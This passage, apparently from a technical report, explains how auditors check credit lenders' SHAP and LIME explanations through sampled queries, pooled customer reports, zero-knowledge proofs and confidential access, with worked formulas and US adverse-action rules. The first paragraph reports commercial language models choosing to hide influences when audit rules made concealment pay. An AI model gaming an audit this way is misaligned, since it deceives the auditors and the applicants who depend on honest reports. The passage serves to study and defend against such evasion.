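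They also gave five commercial language models the choice directly. When the prompt listed the expected reward for each option, the models overwhelmingly hid influences under proportional testing and told the truth under fixed testing rates. When the prompt described only the testing rule, they adapted to it much less. Lenders face different incentives, so the percentages don't carry over to credit reports, but an auditor still has to test a reported zero to find out whether it is false.

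In the running example, suppose the auditor can test one feature per report and the lender reports 2, 2, 3 and 0. Proportional testing never selects the postcode flag because its reported value is 0. With a 10 percent minimum, the auditor tests the flag in 2.5 percent of reports. An understated value for the flag is then no longer certain to escape detection, but collecting 300 tests of the flag would take about 12,000 reports. An auditor concerned about postcodes should give them a larger share of the tests, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues likewise suggest more weight for factors that are critical to safety or that past reports have understated.

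Their tests also change one factor at a time, which misses either-or effects like the penalty in the first section. An auditor can avoid this by varying the other features as well, as in the dummy check above.

### What the procedure assumes

The auditor needs the actual reference cases, because a description of how the lender chose them isn't precise enough. If the lender draws 50 cases at random from a larger population, another 50 will give somewhat different attributions. For a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the average over 50 cases is within 0.38 of the average for the whole population. The difference will usually be much smaller, but it could still exceed the tolerance.

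The second assumption is that the inputs are realistic. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) study models that look for attacks in network traffic. The traffic data follow strict rules. For example, a maximum can't be smaller than the corresponding average. They prove that if two models agree on every input that obeys the rules, and the attribution method uses only such inputs, the two attributions are the same. If the method also uses inputs that break the rules, the attributions can differ, as the marginal attributions for 3·D and 3·Z did earlier.

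The effect also appeared in practice. In six of twelve comparisons, LIME gave exactly the same top features every time it explained a case. When El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed how LIME generated inputs and made those inputs obey the rules, the average overlap between repeated runs fell to 0.575, where 1 means identical. They made both changes at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either.

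Credit files have similar rules. For example, the share of credit in use must equal the balance divided by the limit. Sudjianto and Burakov preserve this relationship by replacing all the revolving credit fields together as a block, but they don't check whether combinations of different blocks are plausible. An auditor testing whether postcodes ever affect real applicants should use only files that could exist. But to recompute marginal Shapley values, the auditor has to use the lender's declared combinations, including implausible ones, because changing the combinations would change the quantity being computed.

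Finally, the same model has to answer both the auditor and the customers. Audit data does not always match the real system. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) cites a data-sharing programme at Meta that suffered a major setback when inconsistencies were found in the data it had given researchers. Experiments have also shown that providers can falsify audit answers and explanations undetected. Yadav and colleagues note that if every decision and explanation comes from a different model, an auditor who sees only those answers cannot tell.

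### Safeguards

The auditor can choose the reference cases, ask the lender to explain the sampled applicants against them, and recompute the results. This prevents the lender from choosing a reference that hides the influence of a feature it would rather not report. It tests the lender's explanation software but not the reports customers have already received, so the auditor also needs to check some of those reports against the original reference.

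The auditor can also collect cases whose correct outcomes are known from an independent source, and check whether the model's answers are about as accurate as they should be. These cases must stay private, which rules out public datasets. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues prove that a provider who knows what the auditor will compare its answers with can always appear both fair and honest. Even with private data, the auditor can detect only large discrepancies, because the auditor has to allow for the mistakes an honest provider's model would make.

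The other safeguard is to resubmit the files of past applicants and check whether the scores match those the applicants received. The records of those scores should come from a source the lender doesn't control, such as the applicants' own letters. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who relies on the audit system alone can't detect altered answers that meet the fairness standard, however many queries the auditor makes.

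When the auditor can match each logged file exactly to an audit query, a single mismatch shows a discrepancy. In lending, the auditor would first have to rule out innocent causes, such as a corrected file or a newer version of the model. If 300 randomly chosen decisions all match, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1 percent on the rate of mismatches.

Often the two sources record different details, and matching them introduces errors. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues tested this on census income data, where they had to infer gender from names and were right 94.2 percent of the time. With 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, they detected altered answers 70 percent of the time. At 94.2 percent matching accuracy, an honest provider would produce about seven mismatches in 127 checks, and 13 or more in only about 3 percent of audits. The auditor has to measure the matching accuracy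 independently, because a provider could overstate the error rate to explain away real discrepancies.

Logged decisions cover only files that real applicants submitted. Most queries in a recomputation combine one person's features with another's, so they have no log entry for comparison. To check that the scores for those queries come from the model that produced the logged decisions, an auditor needs other evidence, such as a cryptographic commitment.

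## What can be checked from decisions and explanations alone?

Consumer groups and journalists usually can't query a lender's model, but they can ask people for their scores, decisions and explanations, then compare them. In 2018, more than 3,000 people donated their reports from Schufa, Germany's best-known credit agency, to a project by two nonprofits. According to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*, data journalists analysed about 2,000 of these reports. Columbia Journalism Review reports they found the scores favoured women, older people and people who seldom moved house. They also learned that Schufa had used four versions of its formula since 1997.

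noyb's *CRIF case shows* (2026) describes how a privacy group in Austria collected more than 28,000 credit scores from over 2,400 people. According to noyb, the credit agency CRIF has no financial information on about 90 percent of the people in its database, so their scores depend on age, gender and address.

A difference in scores between two groups doesn't show which feature caused it. If women missed fewer payments, they would get better scores even from a formula that ignored gender. Volunteers may also differ from the agency's other customers. Explanations could help identify the cause, but only if the group can tell whether they are true. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that one person who receives a single explanation from a remote service cannot verify it alone.

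### Do people with the same explanation get the same decision?

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two tests that use only cases, decisions and explanations:

- Consistency: people who receive the same explanation should get the same decision.
- Sufficiency: people whom an explanation fits should get the same decision, even if they received a different explanation.

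Each person's score on a test is the share of matching cases, from 0 to 1, that received the same decision as that person. The test's overall result is the average of these scores over everyone.

Suppose the lender in the running example refuses anyone who scores 4 or more, and gives the feature with the largest Shapley value as the reason. The applicant with all three problems scores 7 and is refused, with the delinquency given as the reason. Everyone who receives this reason has been refused, so its consistency is 1. But people whose only problem is a delinquency score 3 and get their loans. If 40 of every 100 people with a delinquency also have high card use and a short history, the reason's sufficiency is 0.4. That sufficiency would refute a claim that a delinquency always leads to refusal, but not a claim that the delinquency was only the largest share of the score.

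To estimate consistency from a pool of n cases, the group compares each case with the others that have the same explanation. A case with no match counts as 0, because nobody can check it. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the estimate is at most

4/n + [Σ p(π) · e^(−(n−1)·q(π))]²

Here p(π) is the share of people who receive explanation π. For sufficiency, q(π) is the share of people whom π fits, and for consistency, q(π) equals p(π). The second term comes from explanations too rare to have a match in the pool. If the lender uses K different explanations, the sum in brackets is at most K/(2.718·(n−1)). For a typical error of 0.1, a lender with 20 standard reasons therefore needs a pool of about 420 cases, and a lender with 2,048 different explanations needs about 7,700.

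The paper also gives a simpler formula, K·(12/ε)·ln(3/ε), for a sample size large enough to achieve a mean squared error of ε. This formula is far more cautious and would require 14 million cases for the 2,048 explanations. In an experiment with a decision tree that had 2,048 leaves and used its own paths as explanations, the true consistency was 1, and the estimate reached 0.9 after 4,300 cases.

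Neither test works when every explanation is different. In an experiment with film reviews, one method highlighted the whole review as the explanation for each prediction. Its true consistency was 1, but its estimated consistency was 0 because no two reviews were the same. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that in such cases, no estimation method can distinguish a consistency of 1 from a consistency of 0.5.

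Exact SHAP values always have perfect consistency. Two people with identical attributions have the same total, so if the reference is also the same, they have the same score and the same decision. A lender that falsely attributed the whole difference between the score and the reference to one feature would pass for the same reason, so the test doesn't measure whether the individual numbers are right.

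Exact SHAP lists also rarely repeat. On six datasets, their estimated consistency was between 0 and 0.03. Rounding the values to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95 for income data but left it at 0 for data on chess positions. Sufficiency is harder still to apply, because a list such as 2, 2, 3 and 0 doesn't specify which other people it fits.

The results also depend on who is in the pool. When the researchers divided the income data into two groups with different shares of high earners, anchors had the highest consistency of four methods in one group and SHAP did in the other. A pool of mostly refused applicants could therefore give a misleading result for the lender's customers as a whole.

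### How many cases does it take to check a local rule?

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat an explanation as a region around the case together with a simple rule for that region. For example, the region could be everyone with high card use and a short history, and the rule could be that the lender refuses them all. The rule can also be a linear formula. The auditor has a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations, and wants to know how often the rules are wrong. Three quantities matter:

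- Local loss: the share of cases in a region for which the rule gives the wrong decision.
- Explainability loss: the share of all cases whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, the local error threshold.
- Locality, λ: the share of all cases covered by the smallest region.

The auditor estimates the explainability loss to within ε₂, and may misjudge the threshold γ by a relative amount ε₁. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a procedure that divides the pool in two and checks the explanations in one half against the decisions in the other. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs at most this many cases:

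1/ε₂² + 1/(λ·γ²·ε₁²)

Suppose γ and ε₁ are both 0.1. The auditor must distinguish a local loss of 9 percent from one of 11 percent, which takes about 1/0.01² = 10,000 cases inside the region. If λ is 0.01, only one case in a hundred falls inside the smallest region, so the pool needs about a million cases. If ε₂ is also 0.1, the first term adds only 100 cases.

This is a conservative estimate. Even a pool of 90,000 people, with 900 cases in the region, would give a standard error of 1 percentage point for a 10 percent loss. A pool of 2,400, the size of the Austrian one, would have only about 24 cases in that region, and the standard error would be 6 percentage points, too large to distinguish a good explanation from a poor one.

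The lower bound shows that no cleverer procedure can avoid the problem in general. For any auditing procedure, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the procedure gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time if the pool has no more than this many cases:

c₀ / [m · λ^(1 − c₁·m)], where m is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂

The constants c₀ and c₁ don't depend on the model or the data. When m is small, the bound grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. The bound is a worst-case result, so some lenders' explanations may be much easier to check. The proof assumes that both tolerances are below 1/48 and that λ is less than ε₂², so it covers only regions containing less than about 0.04 percent of cases.

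Regions can be far smaller than that when a model has many features. In one example, the data lie on three spheres with the same centre and slightly different radii. The model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. A linear rule can't follow the curve of the spheres across a large region. For a case on the outer sphere, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the region or the region covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. In 20 dimensions, a rule that is wrong for less than a sixth of its region covers at most about one case in 1.16 billion.

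With the same threshold and tolerance as before, the upper bound for a region this small is about 12 trillion cases. With tolerances of 0.02, the constants in the lower bound's proof rule out reliable audits only for pools of up to about 16,000 cases. Credit data also need not resemble thin spheres, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check anchors on tables with few features.

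Locality is a harsh measure because a single applicant with a tiny region makes it tiny. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in which errors are averaged over all cases. The task is to estimate the average decision in each region. An auditor needs this average when the rule predicts the same decision throughout the region, as an anchor does. The number of cases required depends on how many cases one can pick so that none lies in another's region.

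With 100 separate regions that each cover 1 percent of the data, that number is 100. Reaching a mean squared error of 0.01 then takes about 20,000 cases, again ignoring constants and logarithms. This is far below a million, though the two figures are answers to different questions. Bressan and colleagues still think their result supports the pessimistic conclusion, because more cases are needed when explanations use many small, separate regions.

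### What can pooled SHAP reports show?

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg acknowledge that explanations based on Shapley values don't fit their definition. A list of Shapley values specifies neither a region nor a rule, so their bounds don't determine how many SHAP reports an auditor needs. But a group can still compare the reports with one another.

The group can start with the totals. By efficiency, an applicant's score minus the sum of the attributions equals the reference score, which must be the same in every report that uses the same reference. The group can check this even if the lender never discloses the reference. If one applicant scores 7 with attributions that add up to 7, and another scores 3 with attributions that add up to 2.5, the implied reference scores are 0 and 0.5. Unless rounding or omitted features explain the gap, either one report is wrong or the lender used two references.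 If applicants know their decisions but not their scores, and the lender uses one threshold, every refused applicant should have a larger attribution total than every approved one.

The group can also look for two applicants whose files differ in only one feature. As in a query audit, a difference in their scores shows that the model uses the feature but doesn't refute a reported zero. Suppose the lender uses this formula:

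risk score = 3·D + 4·D·Z − 2·Z

Suppose also that nobody has the flag without a delinquency, and that the reference is an applicant with neither. The correct Shapley values are:

| Applicant | Score | Delinquency (D) | Postcode flag (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delinquency only | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Delinquency and flag | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The flag adds 2 points to a file with a delinquency and subtracts 2 from a file without one, so its average contribution is zero. Yet every real applicant with the flag scores 2 points more because of it. The last two applicants show that the lender does not ignore postcodes, although both reports are correct. The delinquency gets 3 points in one report and 5 in the other. With a fixed reference, this can only happen if the delinquency interacts with another feature, and the flag is the only other feature that differs.

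Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, found the same problem when the reference is a whole population. In their example, the real cases form a ring, and one feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point on the ring even though the output depends on that feature. They prove that a feature is safe to ignore if its SHAP value is zero for every combination of individually possible feature values, including combinations that never occur together. In the table above, the missing combination is a flag without a delinquency, for which the flag would get −2. Shuffling each feature's values across the files produces such combinations, but a group without query access can't get them scored or explained.

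Suitable pairs of applicants may also be rare. A pool of 2,400 people contains about 2.9 million pairs. If the model used 20 independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, only about three of them would differ in one chosen feature and match in all the others. Exact incomes or balances would make matches rarer, while a score based only on age, gender and address would make them much more common. The group also has to know every feature the model uses and confirm that the same version of the model scored both people.

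Another limit is that even honest, exact reports may not narrow down how the model scores other people. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if, for some random sample of cases, it rules out at least one pattern of scores that was possible when only the explained person's score was known. They prove that SHAP values are never informative when the model could be a decision tree of any depth, and that pooling any finite number of reports doesn't help.

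With the marginal value function, a person's SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and its scores for inputs that share at least one value with that person. A deep enough tree can give any scores to any finite set of other people without changing that person's SHAP values. If the group knows a limit on the tree's depth, the reports become informative, because a tree with few leaves can't fit every pattern. A lender could therefore make its reports more useful by disclosing that limit.

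The theorem assumes continuous features, so two people almost never share an exact value. It doesn't cover yes-or-no features like those in the table, where three reports are enough to work out every real applicant's score. Günther and colleagues consider only conclusions that are certain, not those that many reports could make probable. The result doesn't rule out a group catching reports with inconsistent totals.

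### Can a group detect selective reporting?

Some lenders explain a refusal with a counterfactual, such as "you would have been accepted if you earned €10,000 more". The same person usually has many valid counterfactuals, so a lender can show a harmless one and withhold another that mentions gender. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) counts an explanation as cherry-picked if a better one was available by the provider's own criterion. The paper examines how well auditors can detect this at three levels of access.

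An auditor with full access to the stated procedure can rerun it. In the experiments, the provider used a random forest trained on census income data and avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to choose the counterfactual closest to the original case, the auditor found closer ones. When the provider claimed to choose the one with the fewest changed features, the auditor found no discrepancies in the first ten cases and eight in the first 100. At that rate, a random sample of ten would miss the problem 43 percent of the time.

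Even a perfect match shows only that the stated procedure could have produced the explanations. The provider may have tried several criteria and disclosed the one that made its choices look best.

An auditor with partial access may not know the random seeds, the numbers that determine the software's random choices. Hinns and colleagues varied the seeds and compared 100 pairs of runs on the same 500 cases. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other had to avoid the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, which counts as better by a standard measure of quality. An auditor who relied on such measures could not reliably tell selective explanations from chance variation.

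A consumer group that sees only the explanations has the least chance of detecting cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues prove that it can't do so if the provider could be using any model, any explanation method and any criterion. However, a pool can contain useful evidence if the provider has stated its criterion. Suppose a woman's letter lists two changes that would have got her accepted, and the pool includes an accepted man whose file is otherwise identical to hers. Changing only her recorded gender would then have been enough. If the lender claims to report the fewest changes, it has to explain why it didn't report that one. It might answer that its software stops at the first counterfactual it finds, which can happen without any intent to hide anything.

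A group can also refute some claims about the type of model. In a linear model, a higher income either always helps or always hurts. If a lender tells one person that a higher income would have led to acceptance and tells another that a lower income would have, its model can't be linear. Hinns and colleagues note that retail banks have long used linear scorecards, but mostly by custom rather than by law. So the group can use this check only against a lender that has said its model is linear.

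## Can a report be verified while the model stays secret?

A lender that keeps its model secret can use cryptography to prove that the same model produced both a decision and its explanation. The customer can check the proof without seeing the model. The main alternative is to show the model to an auditor in confidence.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment fixes a secret value without revealing it. Suppose the lender's formula is 4·U·H + 3·D. The lender joins the coefficients 4 and 3 to a long random number and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of characters. The lender then publishes the string. The commitment is binding because the lender cannot find other coefficients that produce the same string, and hiding because nobody can work back from the string to the coefficients. Without the random number, a rival could hash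 every pair of small numbers until one matched.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that the prover knows secret values that satisfy a public set of equations. In the example, the secret values are the coefficients, and the equations are satisfied only if the coefficients match the commitment and give the applicant a score of 7. An honest prover can always convince the verifier, and a dishonest one has a negligible chance of doing so. The verifier learns nothing about the coefficients beyond what the score reveals.

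Checking such a proof can take far less work than repeating the calculation. Many systems turn the calculation into additions and multiplications of whole numbers and encode the intermediate results in polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the degree is a million and the verifier tests one random point out of about 2⁶⁴, a false polynomial has about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of passing. The prover can also derive the test point by hashing the proof so far, because it can't control the hash's output. Anyone can then check the finished proof without contacting the prover.

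### ExpProof step by step

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply these tools to LIME, the method that fits a simple formula to a model's outputs for altered copies of a case. They want to stop a provider from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, or from swapping models after an audit. For a lender, the protocol would work like this:

1. Before any applications arrive, the lender publishes a commitment to the model's weights and another to a random number. LIME's settings and the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers, are public.
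2. The applicant submits a file and a second random number.
3. The lender adds the two random numbers and uses the sum to generate altered copies of the file.
4. The lender runs the model on the file and on every copy, fits the LIME formula, and picks out the features with the largest coefficients.
5. The lender returns the decision, the explanation, and a proof that it carried out steps 3 and 4 correctly with the committed weights.
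6. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitments.

The applicant's random number matters because LIME gives different results for different sets of copies. A lender that controlled the random numbers could rerun the software until it got a harmless explanation.

The proof can check the coefficients without repeating the fitting. LIME looks for the coefficients that minimise an error plus a penalty, and the lender supplies a second set of numbers that gives a lower limit on that minimum. The reported coefficients pass if their error plus penalty is within 0.001 of the limit. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues recommend that the customer or a regulator set this tolerance, since a lender could choose one loose enough to admit a poor fit. Even a tight tolerance limits the error of the fit more directly than the error in each coefficient, because quite different coefficients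 can fit almost equally well when the effects of two features are hard to tell apart from the copies.

The experiments used three public datasets, two of them about credit, with 14 to 23 features. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units each, and the random forests had five or six trees. Each explanation used 300 altered copies and named five features. The computer had 64 processors and 256 GB of memory.

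| Model | Method | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.2 minutes | 0.11 s | 10 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.9 minutes | 0.30 s | 18 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.0 minutes | 0.14 s | 16 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.5 minutes | 0.44 s | 17 KB |

BorderLIME handles applicants who are far from the decision threshold. LIME has no contrast to explain if the lender would also refuse every altered copy of an application, so BorderLIME first searches for a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the model's behaviour there. The lender then has to prove the search as well.

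The proofs caused only a small loss of quality. The software works with whole numbers, so the researchers rounded the networks' weights to four decimal places, which reduced accuracy by about 1 percent. They also tried versions of LIME that need less computation and measured how often the fitted formula agreed with the model on 1,000 points near the case. The differences between versions were mostly within the margin of error.

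The number of copies is a greater concern. Agreement with the model improved when LIME used 5,000 copies instead of 300, but the proving times were measured with 300. A proof for the most computationally demanding version of LIME took 125 seconds. If that time grew in proportion to the number of copies, a proof with 5,000 would take about 35 minutes.

The total time also rose with network size, from 125 seconds for 2 layers to 407 seconds for 40 layers. Almost all of the increase came from proving the model's outputs rather than from generating the copies or checking the fit.

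### What does a valid proof leave open?

A valid proof establishes that the lender ran the declared computation on the committed model, but the explanation can still be poor. As an earlier section showed, LIME's weights can rank the delinquency first, tied or last among the three reasons for the refusal, and the lender could supply a valid proof for each version. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues assume that someone has set LIME's parameters honestly, and describe their system as a complement to work on faithful and stable explanations.

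A proof for Shapley values could likewise show that the lender used the reference cases it had committed to, but not that they were a suitable comparison. If those cases were other customers' files, the lender would probably keep them secret, so the applicant couldn't judge them.

The proof also doesn't check whether the applicant's file is accurate. If a credit bureau had wrongly recorded high card use, the proof would still certify the explanation as correct for that file. The applicant can see and dispute the values used in the proof, but needs bank records to show that they are wrong.

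Finally, ExpProof assumes that the provider trained the model honestly. Researchers have shown that a provider can train a model to make biased decisions while its explanations look innocent, and a correct run of LIME on that model would pass every check. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues say that preventing this requires a separate proof of how the provider trained the model.

### Is there a comparable system for Shapley values?

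No published system appears to prove the Shapley values of a model's features. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing zero-knowledge systems for AI into proofs of a model's outputs, proofs of training, and proofs that training had a certain property, such as protecting privacy. None of these classes covers explanations, but this is only weak evidence of a gap, because ExpProof doesn't fit any of them either.

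The closest work concerns the value of training data. In *ZK-Value*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) consider a marketplace where several hospitals sell patient records to a drug company and an operator divides the payment by Shapley value. The players are records instead of features, and a coalition's worth is how well a model performs after training on its records. The operator could secretly move money from a small hospital to an important client, and nobody else could recompute the shares without seeing private data. ZK-Value lets the operator prove in seconds to minutes that the shares were computed correctly, and checking the proof takes less than 4.6 seconds.

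It does this by choosing a value function for which a formula gives the Shapley values directly, so nobody has to evaluate the coalitions one by one. A lender explaining an existing model can't switch to a more convenient value function, because that would change what the attribution measures.

KernelSHAP would be easier to adapt, since it also scores altered files and fits a weighted sum, but the number of scores is an obstacle. Patel's KernelSHAP runs, described earlier, needed 60,000 scores per explanation, 200 times as many as ExpProof's 300 copies. ExpProof took 42 seconds to prove the outputs of its smallest network. At that rate, proving 60,000 scores would take more than two hours. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP doesn't go through the coalitions and might take less computation to prove.

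### What do proofs cost in 2026?

Proving a calculation still takes far longer than doing it. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) measured an earlier proof system on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On a machine with 192 processor cores, the model produced a response in 0.095 seconds, and the proof took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. Their own system is up to 6.84 times faster because it splits the proof into parts that the computer can work on at the same time. Even at that speed, proving would take more than 200 times as long as running the model.

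*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offered such proofs, and that they require too much computation to be practical for the largest models. Credit models are much smaller, so this matters less to lenders. At ExpProof's speed for a small network, a lender that refused 1,000 applicants a day would need the server for about 20 hours a day to prove all the explanations.

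However, the credit models in published tests are very simple. *ZK-SR117* (2026) presents a design for proving fair-lending statistics about a whole group of borrowers and tests it on 409,905 US mortgage records from 2022. The credit model in this test is a logistic regression with four features.

Many credit models use gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents the first system for proving that such a model was trained correctly with the widely used XGBoost method. The proof runs the training data through the finished trees, adds up the results from the leaves to the root, and checks that each split was the best available, so it doesn't have to grow every tree again. This supplies the proof of training that ExpProof lacks, but it doesn't cover explanations.

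For a 100-tree model trained on credit card default data, the proof took 22 minutes on a fast local network and 38 minutes on a slower one, using a single processor thread. The system kept accuracy within 1 percent of ordinary XGBoost. A lender would need this proof only once for each version of the model. But the two sides have to exchange 61 GB of data, and nobody else can check the result afterwards. The method could therefore suit a regulator, but it would be impractical for an applicant using a phone.

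Melissaris and colleagues also found flaws in earlier proof systems. Some of these systems revealed the structure of secret trees, and some accepted calculations that a dishonest provider had altered. Anyone who relies on a proof therefore trusts the people who designed and checked the proof software.

### What more can a trusted auditor see?

An auditor with access to the model's internals can reach conclusions that queries can't support. Casper and colleagues point out that queries can show that a problem exists, but no finite number of them can guarantee that it doesn't without further assumptions. For example, 300 random queries would probably miss a postcode flag that affected one applicant in a thousand, but an auditor who could read the formula would see it at once.

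Access to a model's internals also lets an auditor examine the parts of a system separately. A lender might adjust the model's scores, and queries would return only the adjusted number. For tree-based models, the auditor can recompute path-dependent TreeSHAP values, which queries alone can't reproduce. Casper and colleagues write mainly about large AI models, whose internals researchers still struggle to interpret. The case for access is stronger for scorecards and small sets of trees, which an auditor can analyse completely.

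Documentation can identify the reference and the value function, and internal test results can help the auditor decide where to look. Casper and colleagues add that records of design decisions show whether the developers knew about a problem and what they did about it.

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an auditor must see to detect two kinds of misconduct. In the first, a developer edits a trained model to change a particular person's result. In the second, the developer trains many reasonable models and keeps the one that gives the result it wants. Each row of the table adds to what the auditor had in the row above.

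| What the auditor receives | Can detect editing | Can detect a self-serving choice of model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | no | no |
| Queries | no | no |
| Training data and code | yes | no |
| A plan registered in advance | yes | yes |

The table is based on the assumption that developers won't forge documents, because the penalties for getting caught are severe, but may describe what they did in vague terms. The second kind of misconduct is hard to detect because the chosen model does follow from the disclosed code and data. In a test with 1,899 applicants for home-equity credit, choosing among models whose error was at most 1 percent above a reference model's could reverse the decision for 12.8 percent of applicants. Requiring the models to pass several other performance checks too lowered the figure only to 9.3 percent.

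An attribution report can be faithful in both cases, since it correctly describes the model the developer edited or chose. ExpProof gives some protection because the lender commits to the model before seeing the application, so it can't tailor the model to an unknown applicant. The lender could still target someone whose file it already holds. A proof of training would expose edits to the model, but Chou and colleagues note that the developer supplies the training data and could tamper with that instead.

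A registered plan is practical for a single analysis, such as expert evidence, but less so for a lender that keeps updating its model. When a model changes often, Chou and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions, so that anyone judging a disputed decision can use the version that made it.

### Secrecy, cost and trust

Privileged access could leak a provider's secrets, and Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard. Technical safeguards let auditors run their own analyses on the provider's computers without copying the model. Under physical safeguards, auditors work in a secure room on the provider's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Legal safeguards include confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which financial auditors already follow. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than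 auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

The table compares what each route can establish about one lender's reports.

| Question | Queries | Proof of each explanation | Internals, data, code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the lender carry out the declared method correctly? | yes, within sampling error, if the lender discloses the reference | yes | yes |
| Did the same model make the decision and the explanation? | only by comparison with independent records | yes | only if the auditor can confirm which version was in use |
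| Does the model ignore postcodes? | probably, at best | not without a separate proof | yes, if the auditor can analyse the whole model |
| Are the method and reference suitable? | no | no | the auditor can judge |
| Did someone edit the model after training? | no | not without a proof of training | yes |

The proof protects secrecy best and lets each applicant check their own report, but it works only for the narrowest questions. The auditor can answer more questions, and rerunning an explanation with ordinary software takes seconds rather than minutes or hours. But the public has to trust the auditor's competence and independence, and the auditor has to be sure that the lender hasn't since replaced the model.

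Combining the two routes would solve this last problem. Sanjaya and colleagues note that certifying a model as fair is of little use if the provider can substitute another one. An auditor could inspect the model in confidence and confirm that it matches the published commitment. Each later proof would tie an applicant's decision and explanation to the model the auditor inspected.

The lender could also use a commitment without zero-knowledge proofs. It would publish the commitment when it deployed the model, and later give the weights and the random number to the auditor alone. The auditor would recompute the commitment to confirm the model version, then recalculate a random sample of past decisions and reports. By the 3/n rule used for query audits, 300 matches would limit the share of wrong reports to about 1 percent. This would be cheap enough for lenders to adopt now, but an applicant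 whose report wasn't in the sample would have no proof that it was correct.

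## What does the law require of stated reasons, and what have supervisors found?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US creditors to send an adverse action notice when they refuse an application or worsen the terms of existing credit. The notice must state the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and the reasons must be accurate. This duty dates from 1976. According to Shanklin and colleagues, it is meant to discourage discrimination by making creditors explain their decisions, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

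Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The main points of the official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, are:

- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- If the decision is based on a credit score, the reasons may relate only to factors that the system scored, and the creditor may not leave out a principal one.
- The creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
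- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

Stated reasons may cite only scored factors, so they cannot be based on conditional Shapley values that credit a feature the model ignores, like the postcode flag in the earlier example.

### Two accepted ways to choose the reasons

The CFPB accepts two methods for choosing reasons, along with any other that gives substantially similar results. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing score. The other uses the average among all applicants.

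Suppose the score is 2·U + 2·H + 3·D, where U is high card use, H is a short history and D is a delinquency. The lender refuses anyone who scores 4 or more. An applicant with all three problems scores 7. The applicants who barely pass score 3, and their only problem is a delinquency. Each problem occurs in one out of five applicants' files.

| Comparison | U | H | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who barely pass | 2 | 2 | 0 |
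| All applicants | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The delinquency is the leading reason in one comparison and contributes nothing in the other, but the lender may use either. The numbers in the table are also the marginal Shapley values for the two reference populations, because this formula has no interactions.

Neither method applies directly when a score includes interactions. In 4·U·H + 3·D, high card use has no points of its own to compare with an average. The lender could extend the methods with Shapley values or removal effects, since both give the official results when there are no interactions. The official interpretation doesn't settle which extension is right.

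### What did examiners find?

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) covers auto lenders whose machine-learning scoring models sometimes used more than a thousand variables. Examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied with the law. In particular, the lenders had not validated that their processes for selecting the stated reasons produced accurate results.

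The examiners ordered the lenders to test and validate their methods. The lenders then updated their policies and submitted validation reports, which the examiners were still reviewing in January 2025.

These findings show that lenders had failed to test their methods, not that the reasons they gave were false. They also don't show how common the problem is, because the CFPB preserves anonymity by writing "institutions" even when a finding may concern only one.

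The published findings also don't specify which test a method must pass, so a lender could pick a faithfulness measure that suits its method. A supervisor who can query the model could avoid this problem by recomputing the attributions behind a sample of notices.

### Which US rules still apply?

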